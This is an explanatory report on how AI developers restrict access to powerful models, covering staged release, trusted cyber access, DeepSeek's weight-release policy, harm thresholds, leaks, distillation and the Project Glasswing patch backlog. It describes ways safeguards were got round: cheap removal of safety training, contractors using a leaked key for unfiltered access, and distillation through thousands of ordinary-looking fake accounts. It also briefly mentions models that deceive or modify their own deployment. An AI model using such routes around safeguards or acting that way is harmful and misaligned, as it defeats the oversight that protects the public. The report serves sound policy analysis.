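| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Choose who downloads it and set licence terms | The model itself |
| Fully open | BigScience's BLOOM | Set licence terms | The model, its training data and its code |

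Staged release doesn't quite belong in this list because it describes how access changes over time rather than a kind of access. Every version of GPT-2 was downloadable as soon as OpenAI released it. A developer can also stage a hosted model by gradually admitting more users or unlocking more functions. Or it can move from one kind of access to another, as OpenAI did when it added API access to its image generator DALL·E 2 seven months after launching it as a hosted service.

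A developer that hosts a model can also withdraw it completely. In 2022, Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, is an image generator with public weights. After its release, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down but still circulates widely, according to *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

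Shevlane warns that even if a developer protects a model's weights, publishing the training code and data lets others repeat the training without the part that discouraged unsafe behaviour. He compares structured access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms, and suggests that academics could run tests on a model's inner workings remotely, without receiving a copy.

Removing safety training from a model with public weights is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, using less than $200 of computing. Another group removed it from a hosted model through the developer's fine-tuning service, but the developer of a hosted model can detect such attempts and cancel the customer's access.

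A developer can reverse a step in hosted access more easily than it can withdraw a published file, but it cannot reverse every effect. For example, a user who asked the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still has the answer after the developer closes the account.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Several of the best-known restricted releases of 2026 concern cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers may both ask a model to find a program's weaknesses. A filter based only on the request cannot reliably tell them apart, so it will block many defenders or let many attackers through. Trusted access also takes into account who is asking.

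Suppose a service receives 100,000 such requests, 100 from attackers and the rest from defenders. Its filter blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and mistakenly blocks 20% of the defenders'. The developer then verifies users and removes the filter for those who pass. These users send 60% of the defenders' requests and 2% of the attackers'.

| | Filter for everyone | No filter for verified users |
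|---|---|---|
| Defenders' requests blocked by mistake | 19,980 | 7,992 |
| Attackers' requests answered | 10 | about 12 |

Verification prevents 60% of the mistaken refusals of defenders' requests but lets through about two more requests from attackers. This result depends on careful vetting. If 20% of the attackers' requests came from verified accounts, 28 would get through, almost three times as many as with the filter alone.

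In April 2026, Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it selected through Project Glasswing. This is the strictest kind of trusted access because everyone else is denied the whole model, not just its cyber functions. Some people still gained unauthorised access.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted users cyber capabilities that the company blocks for others. It also has a separate model for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber, so defenders can use a more permissive model while the public keeps using the ordinary ones.

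OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after concluding that it had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in the company's safety policy. According to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

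According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), access began with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access to these capabilities, with less restrictive safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI can release them on a separate schedule only because it hosts the model.

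Anthropic described a three-tier scheme in its post of 6 October, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*. A developer with several tiers can widen access by admitting more people to a tier or by moving a function down to a less restricted tier. If a newly admitted user turns out to be an attacker, the developer can close that account. Moving a function down affects everyone in the lower tier at once, so it needs stronger evidence.

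A tiered scheme also needs rules for deciding which tier a system belongs in. *MAIAM* proposes scoring each system on its capability, its autonomy, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer cannot get looser rules by labelling a powerful model as educational. The proposal rates autonomy on five levels, from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources or modify their own deployment. The two highest levels push a system towards the most restricted tier even when its test scores alone would not.

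The choice of early users also affects what a developer learns. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that outside auditors examine a model during its staged release, and that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. If the developer chooses, auditors may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. A wider range of early users would also reveal more of the ways people might use the model.

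### DeepSeek's policy on public weights

Developers who publish weights cannot use trusted access in the same way, because filters and account verification work only on the service that applies them. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which is known for publishing its weights, released a policy for deciding which of its future models people may download. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) notes that the policy does not withhold any particular model from download.

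DeepSeek assesses public weights separately from access through its website or API, so it could approve a model for its own servers but not for download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that candidates for download must also pass tests without the service's safeguards. This rule is sensible because results from a filtered service would reveal little about what people could do with the downloaded weights.

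Under the policy, DeepSeek gives a model separate levels, from L1 to L3, for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so a model with ordinary overall scores can still be restricted because of one dangerous ability.

| Level | How the model compares with others in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The applicable safety assessment |
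| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Committee approval and written evidence that the remaining risk is well below the red lines |

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, law and product, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It may invite outside experts when necessary. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* adds that DeepSeek must consider releasing L2 weights in stages.

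The policy is a clear change for DeepSeek. When the company published its V3.2 model in December 2025, the documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests, as Transformer pointed out at the time. *MAIAM* and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) had argued that access to a model should depend on its demonstrated safety and the risk it poses.

The levels depend on what other developers have already released. This applies the marginal-risk test, because a model weaker than existing open-weight ones adds little to what people can already download. But the same ability can fall from L2 to L1 within months, once somebody, possibly DeepSeek itself, publishes a stronger model. If several companies used this rule, each could raise the baseline for the others. The red lines are the safeguard against this, but the policy does not require the additional analysis against them at L1.

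DeepSeek considers whether a model tends to behave harmfully, as well as whether it can. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the policy's example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to. That distinction is useful for a hosted model but much less reassuring for a published one, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and change its tendencies. Testing without filters doesn't reveal what a model would do after retraining.

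Liu also doubts that companies will always follow their own safety policies when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's committee is mostly internal, and so are the records it requires for L3 models.

Liu reports that American developers have recently imposed restrictions before release as well. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first phase of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work. Such delays extend staging to the period when only the developer has access to the model.

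### Comparing release conditions by expected harm

The policies described so far use different tests for deciding when to restrict a model. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies and found that Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level, one below "Critical", without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from the thresholds in its February 2026 policy, so that policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

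Anterola and colleagues propose expected yearly harm as a common measure. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply that difference by an "exposure scalar" that depends on how the developer releases the model. The scalar is 1 for a public API and less than 1 for vetted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because people can copy them, remove their safeguards and build them into automated tools.

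Many attacks have several stages, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data, and succeed only if every stage does. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so a small improvement at every stage has a large combined effect. If an attack has five stages, raising the success rate of each from 55% to 60% raises the share of attempts that succeed from about 5.0% to 7.8%.

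Suppose criminals make 1,000 such attempts a year and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is about $503 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate per stage to 60%, the expected harm rises to $1,166 million, so AI adds $663 million. Now suppose the scalar is 0.1 for vetted access and 3 for open weights. All the values in this example are invented.

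| Release condition | Exposure scalar | Harm added by AI each year |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | 0.1 | $66 million |
| Public API | 1 | $663 million |
| Open weights | 3 | $1,989 million |

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI, counts damage above $1 billion as one sign of a catastrophic risk. If that were the limit on yearly harm, a developer could offer this model through a public API but not publish the weights. The decision would change if the true scalar for open weights, which nobody has measured, were below about 1.5. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion figure only as a benchmark because the law concerns damage from a single incident, not a year.

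They describe their numbers as illustrative priors and say that the calculation should not settle release decisions by itself. Their evidence is strongest for the total cost of cybercrime, which they put at about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion), and weakest for the effect of release conditions, which a developer choosing between these options most needs to know. A 0.2% increase in the central estimate would add $1 billion, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate, so national cybercrime statistics could not show whether a release had crossed such a limit.

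To assess how well AI systems can break into networks, the researchers rely on tests such as attacking a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. They warn that success in these tests does not translate directly into success against real targets. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold.

The method's general formula multiplies the scalar by all the harm expected once AI is in use, but its written definition of the scalar covers only the harm that AI enables. The written definition makes more sense, because under the formula, restricting a model to vetted users would appear to prevent attacks that criminals were already making without AI.

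Using a single number also means assuming that the release condition holds. In the example, vetted access adds $66 million of harm a year. If there were a 10% chance that the weights would leak at the start of the year, the expected added harm would be 0.9 × $66 million + 0.1 × $1,989 million, or about $258 million. Almost four-fifths of that would come from the possibility of a leak.

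## How do restricted AI capabilities get out, and how soon?

The last calculation assumed a 10% chance that the weights would leak, but a restricted capability can also get out if outsiders use the hosted model without permission, train another model on its answers, or build an equally capable model themselves.

### Copies of the weights

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and downloaders shared copies with one another. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not recall the copies. In July 2023, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

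Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know that someone has stolen its model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. The report lists 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

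| Level | Attackers the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Developers rarely disclose which security level they meet. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary by attacksurfaceai, puts them at roughly SL3.

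The most recent public statement by a developer is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to a security blogger's account, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but they do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic adds that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. Work on SL5 is at an early stage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in May.

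Anthropic lists ten controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a cap on how fast data can leave its network. The cap is useful because the files are large. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill a terabyte, which would take about nine days to send at 10 megabits a second. That gives the developer time to notice, if the thief has to use the capped connection.

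### Access by people the developer did not approve

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A dozen launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations received access for defensive security work, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen. One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. At the time, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier and had no evidence of effects on its own core systems.

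Anthropic also confirmed in its August report that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models and had used the models outside their assigned work. The access remained open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. This is probably the incident Bloomberg described, since the accounts match on the month, the length of access and the involvement of a contractor, although they differ on how the group got in. The claim that access began on the day of the announcement still rests on press reporting.

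Nobody has reported harm from the incident. The group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic found that the contractors had not reached weights or customer data. But the evidence of harmless use comes largely from people close to the group, and the model was running without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

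Those filters had been off for much longer on the same suppliers' platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated or wrote answers for Anthropic exchanged about 133 million unfiltered messages with its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found 62 suspicious ones outside its authorised testing, none of which showed worrying misuse. These people had permission to use the models, but Anthropic wrongly thought it was limiting what they could do with them.

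*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak was therefore nearly inevitable. His reasoning is sound but incomplete. A small risk per person adds up, as it does across many laboratories, but the confirmed leak came from contractors who prepared training data, so counting only the partner organisations would have missed them.

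The online forum's breach does not prove Lindner's further claim that China must already have breached the model, because the forum group had a contractor's help that a foreign agency might lack. However, Anthropic's account of its security does not rule out a Chinese breach. By June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

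The main difference between unauthorised access to a hosted model and a stolen model file is that the developer can shut off the access. Meta could not do this with the leaked copies of LLaMA, but Anthropic closed the April route in an afternoon. In June, after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company switched both off for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

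### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. It requires a large number of answers, which a developer with a public service sells to anyone who pays, so no break-in is needed. The resulting model runs on someone else's computers, where the original developer can't filter or log its use.

In its September 2026 *Threat Intelligence Report*, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing this covertly with Claude. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures.

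| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | March to April | More than 400,000 |
| SenseTime | Not stated | No figure; allegedly bought Claude transcripts from a data supplier |
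| MiniMax | Not stated | No figure; allegedly used a shell company's network |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had ever detected, with a peak of almost 3 million exchanges in a day.

The Moonshot case shows why it is hard to stop unauthorized access by checking accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fake accounts. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, which is what an ordinary user might send.

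Earlier in the year, a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The advisory may rest partly on information from American AI companies, so it may not be fully independent confirmation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and, as Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* notes, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

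Even if every count is right, the numbers do not measure how much ability the accused companies gained. According to rud.is, Anthropic's own risk assessment counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a model trained on them improves on tests of coding, cyberattack or biology. Xiaomi's alleged total is 40 times that volume threshold and Alibaba's is about 15,000 times, but neither figure shows whether a model improved. Some of Moonshot's traffic also appears to have been used to serve customers with another company's model, not for training. Measuring the gain would require comparing a model trained with Claude's answers against the same model trained without them.

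Anthropic ran a small version of that test to measure its defences, which include replacing some of the model's working text with a shorter paraphrase. When it trained base models on transcripts, the defences clearly reduced the gain in coding and cyber tests, but results in biology were mixed. By the report's cut-off date the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

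Limiting a model to vetted users makes distillation harder, because outsiders can collect few of its answers to train on. Selling a model publicly gives them that access again, even if the model has filters. The publicly sold Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but blocks a broader range of requests. Anthropic says that Zhipu first targeted Fable's cyber abilities, then turned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when Anthropic strengthened Fable's protections. Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become comparatively more attractive as it closes off other ways to obtain its models' capabilities.

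### Independent development

Another developer may build the same capability independently. In April 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service that blocked sexual content and the names of celebrities. Four months later Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, with a filter that users could switch off. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone had used DALL·E 2 at scale to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but found that tools built on Stable Diffusion were widely used to do so.

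OpenAI's restrictions therefore prevented misuse of its own product but delayed such misuse overall by only a few months. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hosting a model rather than publishing it, because OpenAI had also filtered sexual images out of its training data and Stability AI largely had not. If Stability AI had done the same, its published model might have been much harder to misuse.

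Two organisations have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months in 2026. It combines results from many tests into a single index and measures how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at cyber abilities. In July 2026 it found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in its tests of January to September 2025. Commey (2026), who reports both estimates in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that AISI did not publish a model-by-model breakdown for 2025 and that its evidence on longer attacks comes from only a handful of simulated networks.

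These lags only roughly measure lead time, which can be longer. They start from a closed model's public release, but vetted users may get the model earlier. If they get it three months before the public, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the public release, the lag is four months and the lead time is seven. An open-weight model may also do better in tests than in real work, particularly if its developer trained it with those tests in mind. And people who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Moonshot published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

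Lead time can also be shorter than the open-weight lag, because outsiders may steal the weights, get into the hosted service, or buy access to a rival's closed model with the same capability. An open-weight model that trails the closed one by six months on an overall index might also match it at the ability that matters, such as finding software flaws.

An attacker also doesn't always need the best model. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Extra attempts help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, and these estimates exclude staff, equipment and the cost of reaching a real target.

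Competitors also catch up faster when they learn how a leading developer trained its models. RAND researchers extended the scale of security levels to cover this knowledge and identified 44 kinds of attack on it. They consider it harder to protect than weights because it is spread across many places. But they think developers can reduce the risk with measures that most of them probably already use in part.

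The lag also depends on what the companies that publish weights decide. It would lengthen if others adopted DeepSeek's December policy, which requires its strongest models to meet stricter conditions before they can be downloaded.

### Whom a restriction delays

Some people get a restricted capability much sooner than the average lag, and others much later. A state agency can try all four routes at once, while a teenager who wants to deface a website may have to wait until somebody publishes an easy tool. Commey models this difference with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, have the means to find a substitute for a restricted model. Opportunistic attackers mostly lack those means and act when access is easy. Defenders range from large companies to volunteers who maintain free software.

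Each group gets an adequate substitute at a random time, with rate λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release would give everybody the capability, so this is also the chance that release makes a difference to the group at that date. The table uses Commey's illustrative starting values, with λ close to zero for opportunistic attackers.

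| Group | Average wait under restriction | Chance of having no substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders (λ = 0.70) | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers (λ near 0) | Very long | Almost 100% |

With these values, restriction delays opportunistic attackers the longest and the most dangerous attackers the least. Defenders wait longer than sophisticated adversaries, which gives those adversaries a temporary advantage. Commey proves that adversaries gain this advantage exactly when they find substitutes at a faster rate than defenders do. If an adversary already has a substitute, restriction does not delay it and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

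The ranking reverses if defenders gain access faster than adversaries under the restriction. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release after a year adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. The ranking can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Suppose adversaries have a rate of 2, defenders have a rate of 0.5, and the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, release adds 5 × e^(−2) = 0.68 to adversaries' capability and e^(−0.5) = 0.61 to defenders', even though adversaries had better access under the restriction.

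The assumption that each group's waiting time is independent is hard to defend. When a company publishes weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. The lags measured by Epoch AI and AISI end with such a release. A gap between the two groups must therefore come from other routes, such as theft or distillation, or from differences in how quickly they can put a downloaded model to use.

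Commey also considers giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later. For the early access to give a representative defender a real head start, that defender must finish deploying its protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

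where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, an average of just under five months to deploy, so a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If adversaries took five and a half months on average to find a substitute, the middle of AISI's range, the chance would fall to about 53%.

The formula leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, which would give adversaries another way to get the capability and so raise their rate. If such a leak reached adversaries once a year on average, λ would rise from 0.95 to 1.95 and the starting 70% would fall to about 56%.

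Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. The comparison combines the harm from misuse, the benefits of wide access and the permanent loss of control over published weights. Safeguards on open weights may deter casual misusers, although sophisticated users can remove them. With the model's starting values, early access for defenders comes out slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards, and controlled access is third. The best window is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

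Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The share for controlled access depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Controlled access is best at the low end | Controlled access is best at the high end |
|---|---|---|
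| How fast adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| How much harm opportunistic attackers do | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| How large the benefits of wider access are | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| How wide a range of values Commey allows | 7.7% | 32.3% |

The percentages in the first three rows compare the lowest and highest quarters of each range. They show how much of the chosen range favours a policy, not how likely the policy is to be right, because Commey picked the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms rather than estimating them from data. The second row matters most for a decision about restriction. If the main danger is a large number of unskilled attackers, holding a model back can be worthwhile even when states get the capability anyway, because it still delays the unskilled ones.

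## Does the time gained by restricting access get used?

When a developer restricts a model that finds software flaws, approved users can search with it for some months while most attackers cannot. This head start lowers risk only if someone repairs the flaws before attackers get a comparable model. An unrepaired flaw is still as useful to an attacker after a defender finds it, and it may be more useful because the attacker could steal the defender's written description.

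After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real and report it to the people who maintain the software, who then have to write and release a fix, called a patch. The patch protects only the users who install it.

### How many repairs fit into the lead time

Suppose defenders find every flaw on the first day of the head start, and repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which many repairs are quick and a few take very long. If the average repair takes m months and the head start lasts T months, maintainers repair a share 1 − e^(−T/m) of the flaws before it ends.

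Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about four months. If repairs take six months on average, maintainers would repair 1 − e^(−4/6) of the flaws in that time, or about 49%. If repairs take twelve months on average, they would repair about 28%.

| Lead time | Repairs average 2 months | Repairs average 6 months | Repairs average 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 86% | 49% | 28% |
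| 7 months | 97% | 69% | 44% |
| 12 months | Almost 100% | 86% | 63% |

With a six-month average, repairing 90% of the flaws would take a lead of almost 14 months.

These shares are optimistic. If defenders find the flaws at a steady pace over the four months, maintainers who take six months on average to repair a flaw will have fixed only 27% by the end. If defenders find every flaw on the first day but users take another two months on average to install each patch, the share patched falls from 49% to 30%. An attacker may also need only one unrepaired flaw. If a program has five flaws and each has a 49% chance of repair in time, the chance that all five are repaired is under 3%.

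### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, to use such a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that such capabilities will soon spread and describes the project as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

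In June Anthropic added another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* (Willing, 2026). In October it moved the members into one tier of its new three-tier scheme. Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme (Quartz, 2026), which probably made it harder to warn outsiders who used the same code. Anthropic dropped that rule in May.

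Anthropic also uses its models to search for security flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Each suspected flaw is a "candidate". Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for every candidate. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

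| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step before reporting. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, yet only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports covered findings they had reviewed. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many were still waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

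Maintainers did not patch flaws faster as more reports came in. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, recorded 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May, of which maintainers had patched 97. The patched total rose to 421 around the end of August and 629 in early November, or roughly 100 flaws a month in both periods, while the number of reports more than tripled. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws still open.

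The exponential illustration therefore overstates the programme's benefit, because it assumes that each flaw is repaired on its own schedule, however many others are waiting. The record looks more like a queue served by a fixed number of maintainers. If they can repair 100 flaws a month, a four-month lead yields about 400 repairs, or 8% of the flaws reported by November, and a model that finds twice as many flaws only makes the queue longer. The comparison is rough, since many of the reports were recent and the May total may have included duplicates that Anthropic later removed.

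### Counting the repairs

The most persistent outside check on these figures comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws. He uses Anthropic's public ledger, where each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the flaw's details. Anyone can later use the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered those details. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports his 9 November analysis.

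The ledger had 7,349 entries. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries leaves 5,276 distinct flaws. Of these, Anthropic had reported 4,866 that had no recorded fix (92%), had not yet reported 193 (4%), and had marked 217 as fixed (4%). The magazine gives the 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276, but they are almost 13% of the 37,966 candidates. It also says under 0.5% of all the flaws found were fixed, but 217 is 0.57% of the candidates.

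The magazine also describes all 5,276 as validated, which is too strong. Anthropic sent about 63% of its reports straight to maintainers and warns on its dashboard that these may contain false positives. The 94% accuracy figure applies only to findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity doubts the figure because many entries later turned out to be duplicates or were withdrawn.

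The ledger almost certainly undercounts repairs. Between Garrity's September and November analyses, the ledger's count of flaws marked as fixed rose by 15, while the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208. Anthropic hides a flaw's name and project until its disclosure window closes, and its policy at the time allowed 45 days between a patch and the full technical details, so outsiders could not match recent patches to entries. Some maintainers also ship fixes without publishing an advisory, which Anthropic gave as one reason its own count of repairs was probably too low, according to a May press report reposted on longform.social.

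Neither count includes repairs to private code. Shostack + Friends Blog quotes Anthropic as saying that companies had used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. The 4% and 12% figures are therefore estimates for open-source software only, and 12% is the better estimate. Even a released patch does not help users until they install it.

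The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details that would explain why. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about that, the restriction gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic claimed, because attackers could have used another model from the beginning.

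Anthropic wrote in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (8 October 2026) that partners had found many flaws "but we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company was launching new help for defenders in the same post, so it had a reason to stress how much remained to do, but the statement fits its own totals.

Attackers may not have been using the backlog. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of publicly recorded flaws had risen sharply in 2026 but the number that attackers exploited had not grown from the year before. The restriction may have kept the capability away from attackers, or most of these flaws may be of little use to them. If most are of little use, both the slow repairs and the head start matter less than the totals suggest.

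### The load on maintainers

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches. Reports that don't identify real security flaws add to the work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed flaws of low severity.

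Severity ratings are another problem. Maintainers use them to decide what to fix first, but the ratings don't help if almost everything is rated urgent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans an open-source project and sends the findings straight to its maintainers. This avoids the shortage of outside reviewers, but the maintainers must sort the real flaws from the false reports themselves. Garrity objects that the burden is moving to the volunteers whom Glasswing promised to help.

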